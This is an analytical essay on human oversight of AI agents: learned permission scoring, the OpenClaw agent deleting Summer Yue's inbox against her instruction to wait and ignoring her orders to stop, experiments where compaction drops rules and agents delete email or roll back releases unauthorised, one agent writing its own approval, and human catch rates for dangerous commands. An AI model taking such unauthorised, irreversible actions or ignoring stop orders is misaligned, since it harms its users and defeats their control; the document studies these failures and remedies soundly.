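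Hedwig learns from approvals and refusals as the developer works. It describes each proposed action with 13 numbers, such as the size of the change, the model's confidence, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. It then calculates a score between 0 and 1,

*s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₁₃*x*₁₃.

The *x* values describe the action, the *w* values are the weights Hedwig has learned, and *b* is a constant. In the standard form of this method, each decision changes every weight *w*ᵢ by η(*y* − *s*)*x*ᵢ, where *y* is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and η sets the speed of learning. An approval therefore raises the score of similar actions in future.

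In the demonstration, Hedwig asks the developer only if the score is below 0.20. Between 0.20 and 0.90, the action goes ahead and Hedwig marks it for later inspection, and above 0.90 it appears only in the session summary. An action with a score of 0.25 would therefore run before the developer saw it. That may be reasonable for code she can restore, but Hedwig doesn't yet take into account whether an action is reversible, so a deletion would need a hard constraint.

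Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two small programming tasks. For a cautious developer, a judging model labeled four of the 11 changes as needing a question. Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Claude Code asked about two and skipped two that its written instructions told it to raise. For a permissive developer, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions and Claude Code asked none. The developers' past decisions were synthetic, each test ran once, and the comparison excluded Claude Code's built-in permission prompts. The results show that learning can change when an agent asks, but not whether real developers would be better protected.

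The main objection to learning from approvals is that people don't always mean them. Salerno and colleagues also surveyed 115 practitioners, and about a third of those who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee stopped caring after the agent kept asking for similar things, and another often approved requests in a rush to finish. The researchers conclude that repeatedly clicking "allow" is not in itself evidence that someone wants the system to make the same decision for them.

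Suppose the analyst would object to one in ten requests of a certain kind if she read them, but she has just approved thirty in a row. If she read all thirty, the chance that she would approve them all is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so the approvals are strong evidence that she objects to fewer than one in ten. If she read only three and clicked through the rest, the chance is 0.9³, or about 73%, so the approvals are very weak evidence. Hedwig makes the same update in both cases, because *y* is 1 each time. Hedwig also records how carefully a developer reviews changes, which might help to tell the two cases apart, but Shukla and colleagues haven't tested it with real users.

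In Wu and colleagues' data, when people wrongly believed that a tool needed a piece of information, they shared it about 78% of the time. A system that predicted every choice correctly would score 100% for accuracy while reproducing these mistakes.

Learning from approvals could still help if people give each prompt more attention when there are fewer of them. But a mistaken permission does more harm than an unnecessary question, so approvals and refusals shouldn't count equally as evidence. A refusal can make the agent more cautious immediately, while a run of approvals could lead the harness to offer the analyst a standing permission, for example to retrain the forecasting model without asking until the end of the month. She might accept that offer without reading it too, but it would leave a record with a scope and an end date that she can find and revoke.

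## How an instruction to wait gets lost

In February 2026, Summer Yue asked an AI agent to look through her email and suggest what it would archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting the inbox. The story spread widely partly because Yue was director of superintelligence alignment and safety research at Meta (Fortune, 2026).

### What happened to Yue's inbox

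The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that ran on Yue's Mac mini and took messages from her phone. Willison (2026) reproduced her posts, including a screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it to stop in three different ways. It kept running commands, including one to "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" apart from messages on its keep list. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer.

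Yue said the same routine had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction in the process.

The posts show the instruction, the delete commands and the ignored orders to stop, but the cause is less certain. The posts Willison reproduced don't include the summary, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes the compaction explanation to Yue. TechCrunch, whose story appears in Powered by AI's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* (2026), could not independently verify what happened and suggested that the agent may have gone back to its instructions for the test inbox. Tom's Hardware adds that the agent was already archiving old email from other accounts when Yue asked it to check this one too. These explanations are compatible, because if the archiving task stayed in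 the prompt and the exception for the new inbox disappeared, the agent would have treated that inbox like the others.

The agent's own account suggests that it hadn't lost the rule. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, it told Yue afterwards that it remembered her rule and had broken it, put the number of emails at "hundreds", and wrote a new rule into its memory. This is weak evidence, because a model generates its explanation of earlier behaviour after the fact. If Yue mentioned the rule when she asked, the rule was back in the prompt. Compaction also doesn't obviously explain why the agent ignored her orders to stop, which she sent after the deletions had begun. The harness may have held her messages until the agent finished its turn, but her posts don't show whether it did.

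Yue called it a "rookie mistake" in a reply that Futurism's *Safety Last* quotes, and said that weeks of success on the test inbox had made her overconfident. If the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, she learned little about this risk from those weeks.

### Why a summary leaves the rule out

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls an instruction like Yue's a side constraint. It governs how the agent may do a task and stays in force on later turns. The task's goal is the same without it, so its absence is hard to notice.

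The problem starts with the prompt that requests the summary. Anthropic's standard version instructs the model to include anything that would help the work continue, such as the current state, next steps and lessons learned, but doesn't mention limits on what the agent may do. The summaries are also very short. In Wang and colleagues' tests, conversations of about 100,000 tokens became summaries of roughly 350 to 860 tokens. Longer conversations produced summaries that were hardly longer, so more of the material had to be left out.

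A rule about waiting is easily left out of a summary. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Missing Boundary* that people and models describe progress by what the agent has done, what remains, and what to do next. A prohibition is none of these, so a summary without it still reads as complete. An agent that obeys the rule also leaves little trace of it. In the forecasting example, the double imports appear in the query results, the diagnosis and the report, while the analyst's instruction to change nothing may appear only once, near the start.

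When a model summarizes a conversation, it is more likely to drop an instruction to wait that came near the start. The request for a summary comes at the end, and models tend to keep rules that are closer to it. One summarizer that Wang and colleagues tested on agents' sessions kept 36% of rules from the start, 57% from the middle and 80% from the end.

A summary of the analyst's session might therefore read: "Goal: fix the sales forecasts. Found: the import ran twice on nine dates. Next: remove the extra rows and retrain." The facts are right, but the summary doesn't show that the next step is only a proposal, which the analyst has yet to approve. If she types "continue", meaning "finish investigating", the agent can easily read this as permission to delete the rows. Any later summary will draw on this one, so the instruction to wait will stay missing unless somebody repeats it.

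This breaks the first premise of the argument for checkpoints, whereas a summary that omits a refusal breaks the fourth.

### The inbox experiment

Wang and colleagues recreated Yue's situation under controlled conditions. They filled a mailbox with 460 emails, most of them from the archive of the energy company Enron, and asked an agent to suggest deletions but wait for approval before deleting anything. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Its delete tool did not require approval, so the instruction was the only safeguard against early deletion.

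The harness compacted the conversation with OpenClaw's summary prompt once it passed 100,000 tokens. A scripted user then sent a message such as "Keep going", which encouraged the agent to continue but didn't authorize any deletion. The researchers produced 20 summaries and continued from each with five different phrases, making 100 sessions in total.

| Stage | Sessions with an unauthorized deletion |
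|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the rule restated | 13 of 100 |

The agent deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary included it (8%). Losing the rule made a deletion much more likely but far from certain. In one of the failures, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails.

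The last row of the table is the most troubling. The agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions even though the researchers had added the rule to the first message after compaction, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation. In one session, the agent wrote something resembling an approval itself and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, and went on to delete eight emails.

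The experiment was limited to one model, released in 2025, and one kind of task. The 100 sessions branch from only 20 runs, so the zero before compaction is consistent with a true rate of up to about 14%. An agent with a million-token context window could have read this whole mailbox, about 157,000 tokens, without compaction, unless its harness was set to compact earlier. But the comparison between the last two rows is well controlled, because both used the same summaries and mailboxes.

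### How many rules survive

To measure how often summaries lose rules in general, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 side constraints, such as "Don't send any messages or emails on my behalf". They inserted each one into long records of chats, agents' work with tools, and online research, then compacted the records into summaries. Another model judged whether each summary still contained the rule, and its judgments matched a human's on all 50 summaries that both checked.

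On average, 17% of the rules survived, but the results varied widely between methods. Two of the methods don't write summaries (one keeps only the last five turns, and the other deletes individual words), and they lost nearly all the rules. GPT-5.4-mini, the only proprietary model, kept about 50% on average, while the other methods together kept about 6%. With the same prompt, however, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the rules in the research records and only 6.7% in the chats.

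The chats were an unusually hard test because the researchers had made each one by joining about 128 separate conversations. A summarizer might reasonably drop a rule from the first conversation as no longer applying by the last. But Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that programmers had written in real requests for code changes, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

A model that loses a rule doesn't always break it. After compaction, a model still chose the permitted option for 80% to 86% of the programmers' constraints, probably because many of them ask for things a careful programmer would do anyway. A long conversation can apparently weaken a rule even before compaction removes it. With an uncompacted record of tool use, the model followed the inserted rule in only 65% of cases, compared with 46% when there was no rule. When the rule came right after a summary, the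 model followed it in about 98% of cases.

Users can make a rule a little more likely to survive summarization. Calling a rule important raised one summarizer's retention from 9% to 22%. Repeating it also helped, but most of the gain came within ten repetitions, and few people would repeat an instruction ten times.

### Company rules and safety norms

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) studied the rules that organisations set for their agents. In each of nine tasks, the agent received a rule, did some unrelated work, and then received a request that the rule forbade. A program checked whether the agent's final tool call broke the rule. The study covered seven models and 1,323 episodes.

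No model broke a rule when the whole conversation was in the prompt. After compaction, models broke a rule in 30% of episodes, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Models that had never received the rule did what it forbade 47% of the time, so compaction removed almost two thirds of the rule's effect. Models never broke the rule when the compaction summary kept it, but did so in 38% of episodes when the summary left it out.

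Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table gives the percentage of episodes with a violation, out of 15 for each combination.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM seemed the most obedient model, but it broke the rules about half the time when it worked from another model's summary. Its good record came mostly from its own summaries. A company that uses a careful model as its agent and a cheaper one to write the summaries could lose much of the benefit of the careful model.

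The kind of rule matters even more. Five of Chen's tasks used arbitrary company rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders or on spending more than $100. The other four used safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for the company rules but by only 6 for the safety norms, because training has already taught models to refuse many requests that break those norms. A company that tested its agent only on obviously dangerous requests would therefore see little change. The analyst's instruction belongs with the company rules, because deleting duplicate rows is ordinary, helpful work that is wrong only because she said to wait.

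The rule's position in the prompt also affected how often compaction led to violations. Many harnesses don't compact the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions. When Chen put the company rules there, compaction caused no additional violations. Violations rose by 50 points when the rules were in a user's message, 45 when they were in a memory entry and 33 when they were in a tool's output. Persistent memory therefore doesn't protect a rule if the agent retrieves it once, early in the session, and the harness then leaves it out of the summary.

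Chen deliberately made the summaries very short, so 30% may be too high for harnesses that allow longer ones. When the summary limit rose from 15 words to 300, the violation rate fell from 28% to 7%. But long sessions go through compaction repeatedly, and in a separate test the violation rate rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction.

### What else has to go wrong

An agent that has lost a rule can break it only if a forbidden action is available. Ying and colleagues, at Tencent's Zhuque Lab, examined these conditions separately in 1,800 simulated runs with five models. In 1,200 of the runs, they varied whether the agent was under pressure to finish, whether its context included the limits on its authority, and whether a forbidden action was available. The agent could always finish the task in a permitted way.

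When a forbidden action was available, agents took it in 55% of runs if the limits were missing and in 9.3% if the limits were visible. When no forbidden action was available, the rate was zero in both cases. Pressure had a smaller effect, raising the rate from 49% to 61% when the limits were missing and a forbidden action was available.

The researchers then tested agents under pressure on ten new kinds of task, with the limits missing and a forbidden action available. Agents overstepped in 62% of 250 runs, and in none when the limits were restored. In one task, the agent was supposed to prepare the rollback of a faulty software release and wait for the release owner's approval. Without that limit in its context, it carried out the rollback in all 25 runs.

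In a final comparison on four of these tasks, violations occurred in 87% of runs when the summary left out the limits and in none when it kept them. The researchers had removed the limits on purpose and picked tasks with high violation rates, so the 87% doesn't measure how often real summaries cause harm. But the comparison does show that shortening a conversation is harmless if the summary keeps the limits.

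### Why ordinary benchmarks miss the problem

Compaction does not seem to do this much damage to agents' work in general. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found that it barely changes test scores. They ran coding agents on three benchmarks of tasks that take hours, and varied how early the harness compacted the conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well at every setting, although the GPT models went through 15 to 28 compactions per run at the earliest one. Only GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, did clearly worse, and mainly on one benchmark.

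What agents can recover from their files explains much of this. In ProgramBench, one of the benchmarks, an agent has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. If a summary omits a detail of the work, the agent can reread its own code. But the three rules against copying the original, using the internet, and submitting work that isn't original appear only in the first message, so the agent can't recover them from its files.

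On average, the first summary in a run omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted about half a rule per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex nearly all three. The score is the share of tests that the rebuilt program passes, so it doesn't reflect these omissions. Yue's agent would likewise have scored well on a benchmark that measured how much old email it cleared.

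Salle and colleagues did not show that losing the rules led to cheating. Some agents cheated, but they started before the first compaction, so that loss can't explain why they began.

The researchers also examined 44 real coding sessions where users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries kept 81% of them, far more than the 17% in Wang and colleagues' tests. The sessions came from people using Claude Code on their own projects, so the instructions were probably easier to connect to the work than rules inserted into unrelated text. The summaries dropped 6% of instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone, the two groups that include instructions to wait.

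### Keeping the rule in force

The simplest remedy is to ask for a better summary. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's prompt telling the model to preserve every lasting constraint. In the difficult chat records, this raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% for another. OpenClaw's prompt already has a section for constraints and preferences, but 15 of the 20 summaries in the inbox experiment still omitted the rule.

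A more reliable approach is to store the rules outside the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message as it arrived and copy any lasting rule into a separate list, which the harness added after every summary. The list captured between 90% and 95% of the rules, depending on the kind of record, and a model that received it made the permitted choice 93% to 96% of the time. The small model did worst on rules about actions, such as "wait for my go-ahead", missing about 12% of them.

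The extractor reads only what the user writes, so it would miss a rule in a policy document that the agent opened. It also has to decide whether an instruction is meant to last, and it discards doubtful cases. If it discarded too little, the agent would apply old instructions to work they were never meant for. Someone also has to take rules off the list. Once the analyst has approved the deletion, "change nothing until I agree" no longer applies to it, and an agent that still sees the rule may ask her again.

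In Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, the harness stores the exact words of a rule it has already been given, puts them back after every compaction and checks that they are still there. Pinning reduced violations to zero for all seven models and added only about 47 tokens to the prompt. It didn't make the agents too cautious either. They completed 99% of permitted actions with pinned rules, compared with 90% when the rule was simply somewhere in the conversation. But pinning works only for a rule that someone can state in a sentence or two, and somebody has to recognise it as a rule first.

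Both remedies guarantee at most that the agent sees the rule, and the 13 remaining failures in the inbox experiment show that this may not be enough. Chen's perfect result is consistent with those failures because Chen's agents faced one forbidden request and made one final tool call, whereas the inbox agent had to work through hundreds of emails and kept receiving messages that urged it to continue. Even a small risk adds up over a task like that. If an agent had a 1% chance of ignoring the rule at each decision, it would break the rule at least once in about 13% of sessions with 14 decisions.

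A rough calculation suggests that extraction would have cut unauthorized deletions in the inbox from 30% of sessions to about 15%. This assumes that the list caught 88% of such rules, and that the agent broke listed rules 13% of the time and rules the list missed 30% of the time. Even 15% would be too high for a customer database.

Enforcement in the harness, such as an approval gate on the delete tool, works even if a summary omits the rule. Ying and colleagues' results support this, since none of their agents overstepped when the forbidden action was unavailable. But a harness can enforce only what it can detect. Of ProgramBench's three rules, it could fully enforce the ban on internet access by cutting off the network. It could block some kinds of copying, but it has no simple test for whether code is original. Rules that the harness can't check have to stay in the prompt, where extraction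 and pinning are the best protection available.

Someone also has to set up enforcement before the task starts, but Yue typed her rule into the conversation, as most people would. A harness could use an extracted rule to switch on a gate, much as Hedwig turns some typed rules into hard constraints. But if the extractor missed the rule, the gate would never switch on. For deletions, it is safer to have the gate on from the start and let the user turn it off. Yue's agent would then have had to show her the command to trash everything older than 15 February before running it, though this would have protected her inbox only if she read the command.

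## Whether people catch what they are shown

The third premise of the argument for checkpoints concerns whether someone in Yue's position would read the command and refuse it. Most of the evidence comes from programmers, who answer more permission prompts than anyone else.

### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the decision with an experiment on 1,053 testers whom a research vendor hired for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The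 command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands the two disagreed on, and the rest of this table is calculated from these figures.

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
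| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers would have added almost nothing to the automated reviewer. If either could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, six more than the automated reviewer alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands the automated reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the dangers it missed were probably harder for people to see too.

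People also did worse as sessions went on, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed the same.

With this many testers, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The design raises more serious doubts. Anthropic tested its own product and benefits if customers let agents run for longer. It doesn't list the commands or explain who chose them, so they may have been a kind its reviewer handles well. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the reviewer stopped in the experiment, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. These gaps mostly affect the reviewer's 89%. Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but points out that the automated reviewer missed 11%.

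The human figure depends more on the setting. A tester loses nothing if files in a test environment disappear, and may assume the vendor has ruled out real harm. A developer with a year of work in the folder has more reason to read the prompt. But people who know someone is evaluating them may take more care than usual. And if the planted command had little to do with the task, it should have been easier to spot than a mistake the agent made while doing the work. It is hard to say which of these effects is largest. Even developers three times as attentive as the testers would have approved about six in ten of the commands.

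Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show whether a few people catch nearly all of them or everyone catches a few. In the first case, a company could look for the careful people and send them the important requests.

The fall from 17% to 5% is less reliable than the overall figure. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the planted command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who saw the command late may have differed from the others, for instance by approving faster and so getting through more prompts. The fall could therefore reflect either fatigue or a difference between the testers.

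Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. The figure for automated review was 2.4%. Users chose which kind of review to use and flagged sessions aren't typical, so the difference may not be due to the reviewer. Serious harm still occurs in real projects with manual approval, though some of those actions may have run without a new prompt under a rule the user had set earlier.

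### What a refusal rate shows

In real use, people approve nearly every request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put the share of approved prompts at 93% in March, and by August it was 97%. Anthropic suspects that many users click through by reflex, but an approval rate is evidence about attention only if one knows how many requests deserved refusal. A perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were fine. The experiment avoids this problem because every tester's planted command deserved refusal.

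The 97% figure also covers only the prompts that people still see. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. There is good reason to expect this, because a plan is in ordinary language and comes while the user is still thinking about the task. A permission prompt may interrupt her while she is doing something else, or contain a command she can't easily read.

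But equal attention could produce the same numbers. Suppose a user notices nine in ten of the things she would object to, in both plans and commands. If she would object to 3.3% of commands and 43% of plans, she will refuse 3% of the commands and 39% of the plans. She could plausibly object to plans this much more often because a plan contains many decisions. If she has a 3% chance of objecting to any one decision, independently of the others, she has a 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%, chance of objecting to something in a plan with 16 decisions.

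A user may also refuse a plan simply because they prefer another approach, and the agent loses only the time it took to write the plan. Testing whether people examine plans more closely than permission prompts would require planting the same mistake in both and comparing how often people catch it.

### What programmers say they do

Programmers differ in how carefully they say they read permission requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 people answered the permission questions and could choose more than one answer: 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. About a third said they check which file the request names, and a quarter said they focus on the command or the title. One of the 18 practitioners the researchers interviewed said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

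More than three quarters of them say they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% say they do so when a request is unexpected. If these reports are accurate, the analyst in the forecasting example is more likely to read a delete command than a routine query. But 70.1% also say they pay close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that only 13.6% of testers refused a clearly dangerous command. The two groups were different people in different circumstances, but people may also be poor judges of their own attention.

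Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents and asked how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. Of these users, 64% did so often or very often for at least one kind. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for access to the internet and connected services. The 64% is easy to over-interpret because it counts someone who lets an agent search the web from an isolated machine the same as someone who approves deletions unread.

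Among people who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be chance. A programmer who reviews the finished code carefully can therefore still be careless about approving the actions that led to it. Reviewing the code might not reveal a deleted table or a leaked password, because neither has to leave a trace there.

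Respondents who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained when the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. For six of the seven kinds of action, the 65 respondents who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more approvals without close review than the others.

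The explanation may be that people who approve freely run into more incidents, since hearing about one is unlikely to make people careless. But if telling people about the dangers were enough to make them careful, we would expect those who had heard about an incident to approve less freely.

Wu and colleagues also found no sign that people who give their agents more freedom compensate by examining requests more closely. In 48 of 77 combinations of work type and action type, people who gave their agents more freedom also approved more requests without close review.

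### Finding mistakes in an agent's work

The dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment looked dangerous, but the faulty deletion in the forecasting example looks harmless. The analyst can recognise the mistake only by comparing the affected dates with the dates of the double import. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft that come closer to testing this kind of judgement. In each study, twelve employees of a large technology company were asked to check the work of the Magentic-UI prototype.

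In the first, participants ran three tasks at once and could watch, correct or take over from the agent. The tasks were to order a pizza, collect tuna recipes, and work out whether annual passes to an aquarium would save a family money. Of the 31 completed attempts, 16 produced a wrong result. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three reached the right answer. In the pizza task, one participant believed the agent's log, which recorded three items added to the basket, but the basket held two.

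Participants complained that the log was long and repetitive, so the researchers made three shorter displays for the second study. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A "citation" display gave a paragraph explaining the answer, with links to screenshots. A "specification" display listed the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions, for instance that the family would bring no guests. Participants looked at finished tasks and judged whether the answer was right.

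Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. The specification took the longest, at nearly nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others. Each display had its own tasks, so some of the difference may be because some mistakes were easier to spot. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. This may be why the flowchart did worst, since it showed a sensible series of steps but hid the mistakes within them.

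The final study directly compared Magentic-UI's ordinary display with a new one that linked the specification to the full log. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers they saw were wrong. They judged 72.9% correctly with the ordinary display and 77.1% with the new one, a difference of two answers out of 48.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
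| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after missing one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display didn't help people catch any more mistakes. The whole gain came from two right answers that people rejected with the ordinary display. People who caught a mistake did so faster with the new display, but there were so few cases that the difference could be chance. More worryingly, people who missed a mistake were more confident with the new display, so they would have had less reason to look again.

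One likely cause is that the display relied on the agent's own account to mark each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. In the forecasting example, a tick beside "Only duplicate rows affected" would reassure the analyst about the claim she needs to check. A count that the harness takes from the database would avoid this problem.

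Participants in the second and third studies judged finished answers, and their decisions had no irreversible consequences. In the final study, they had about five minutes for each answer, far more than most people give a permission prompt, but they still missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display.

### Habit and deference

Two older lines of research help explain these results. One is on habituation, the fading of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. Salerno and colleagues cite studies in which people paid less attention to security warnings after repeated exposure. Someone who has clicked through a prompt fifty times without harm is likely to click through it the next time, even if its text has changed.

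Automation bias can affect even the first request of the day, if the person assumes that the agent has already done the checking. Wu and colleagues cite research showing that people also monitor automation less closely when they are busy with something else, as programmers often are while an agent works. These problems extend beyond language models. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI system did worse on average than the better of the two would have done alone.

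Habituation could explain why the testers' catch rate fell from 17% to 5% during a session, but it can hardly explain why about five in six missed the command early on, unless they were already habituated from earlier work. If those early misses came from deference to the agent, showing people fewer prompts will not prevent them.

Experts defer to agents even when they have time to think. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a randomized trial with 50 professional analysts, who used a coding agent to evaluate a policy from observational data. The analysts faced four decisions about method, each with two defensible options. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The analysts, who didn't know about the coin flip, chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected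 by chance.

Both options were defensible, so the trial doesn't show how often analysts would accept a bad one. But it does show how little the analysts contributed to the decision. More than half of them later considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

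In the forecasting example, the analyst could reasonably either delete the surplus rows or keep them and filter them out during training. If the agent argues well for deletion, she will probably choose it and sincerely believe that she weighed both options. The record will show that a human made the decision and gave reasons, but an auditor reading it could not tell whether she would have made the same choice if the agent had argued for filtering.

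### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users move away from approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026, when the agent still asked for approval by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar span of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%.

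Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but now do so by letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. On this view, effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and a person who ignores fifty prompts but watches the work may be a better overseer than one who dutifully clicks through them all.

The figures are compatible with this, but they have other explanations. An agent that doesn't stop for approval has longer turns, which leave more time to interrupt, so interruptions per turn could rise even if people watched no more closely. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who kept using the product, and they may have differed from other users from the start.

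People also interrupt mostly for reasons other than danger. In Anthropic's sample, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Similarly, 65% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they step in when the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, but only 34% said they do so when it is about to run a risky or destructive command.

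People can more easily interrupt an agent that is gradually going in the wrong direction than one that deletes something instantly. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible. Interruption could therefore be adequate for most of an agent's work but useless for the few actions that most need a safeguard.

People also seem to be less involved in harder work. Through the same interface, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Claude classified the calls from what it could see of each one, so these figures are approximate, and a person may have reviewed some of the work later. But one would expect this gap if approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

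### What European law expects of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for unexpected behaviour, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias, which the system should help overseers remain aware of.

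These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, from 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. For high-risk systems built into other products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing trade body. An agent that ranks job applicants would count as high-risk, but one that repairs a retailer's sales forecasts probably would not.

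Anthropic's testers had several of the powers that Article 14 describes. They could see the command, refuse it and take as long as they liked to decide, but 86% of them approved it. A system could therefore give its overseer every power the article describes and still let through most of the dangerous actions. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a regulator could treat a catch rate of 13.6% as a failure, but the article sets no minimum rate and doesn't require anyone to measure one.

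Expecting overseers to stay aware of automation bias may also achieve less than it seems to. Wu and colleagues' respondents who knew about incidents were not more careful, although knowing about incidents isn't quite the same as knowing about one's own bias. Herdağdelen and colleagues' analysts mostly didn't mention the agent's influence. A company could test whether its overseers are effective by occasionally planting harmless copies of dangerous requests, as Anthropic did in its experiment, and counting how many they refuse.

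### Fewer checkpoints, better presented

One objection is that these results count only against badly designed checkpoints, where people have to notice the one request that matters among hundreds of nearly identical ones. People might judge much better if an agent stopped only a few times a week, before actions that could do real damage, and showed clearly what each would do.

Testers caught more than three times as many dangerous commands early in a session as they did after 50 prompts. Users refuse plans far more often than commands. Wu and colleagues found that programmers who inspect diffs, the line-by-line record of what a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve four kinds of action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to databases or production systems. A diff gives them something definite to check. This is only a correlation, and careful people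 may be more inclined to read diffs. But people who consulted documentation were no more careful, so a general habit of checking doesn't seem to explain it.

In the same survey, 65% wanted an agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check in when instructions were ambiguous. People may look more carefully at a checkpoint they asked for than at one the harness imposes on every command.

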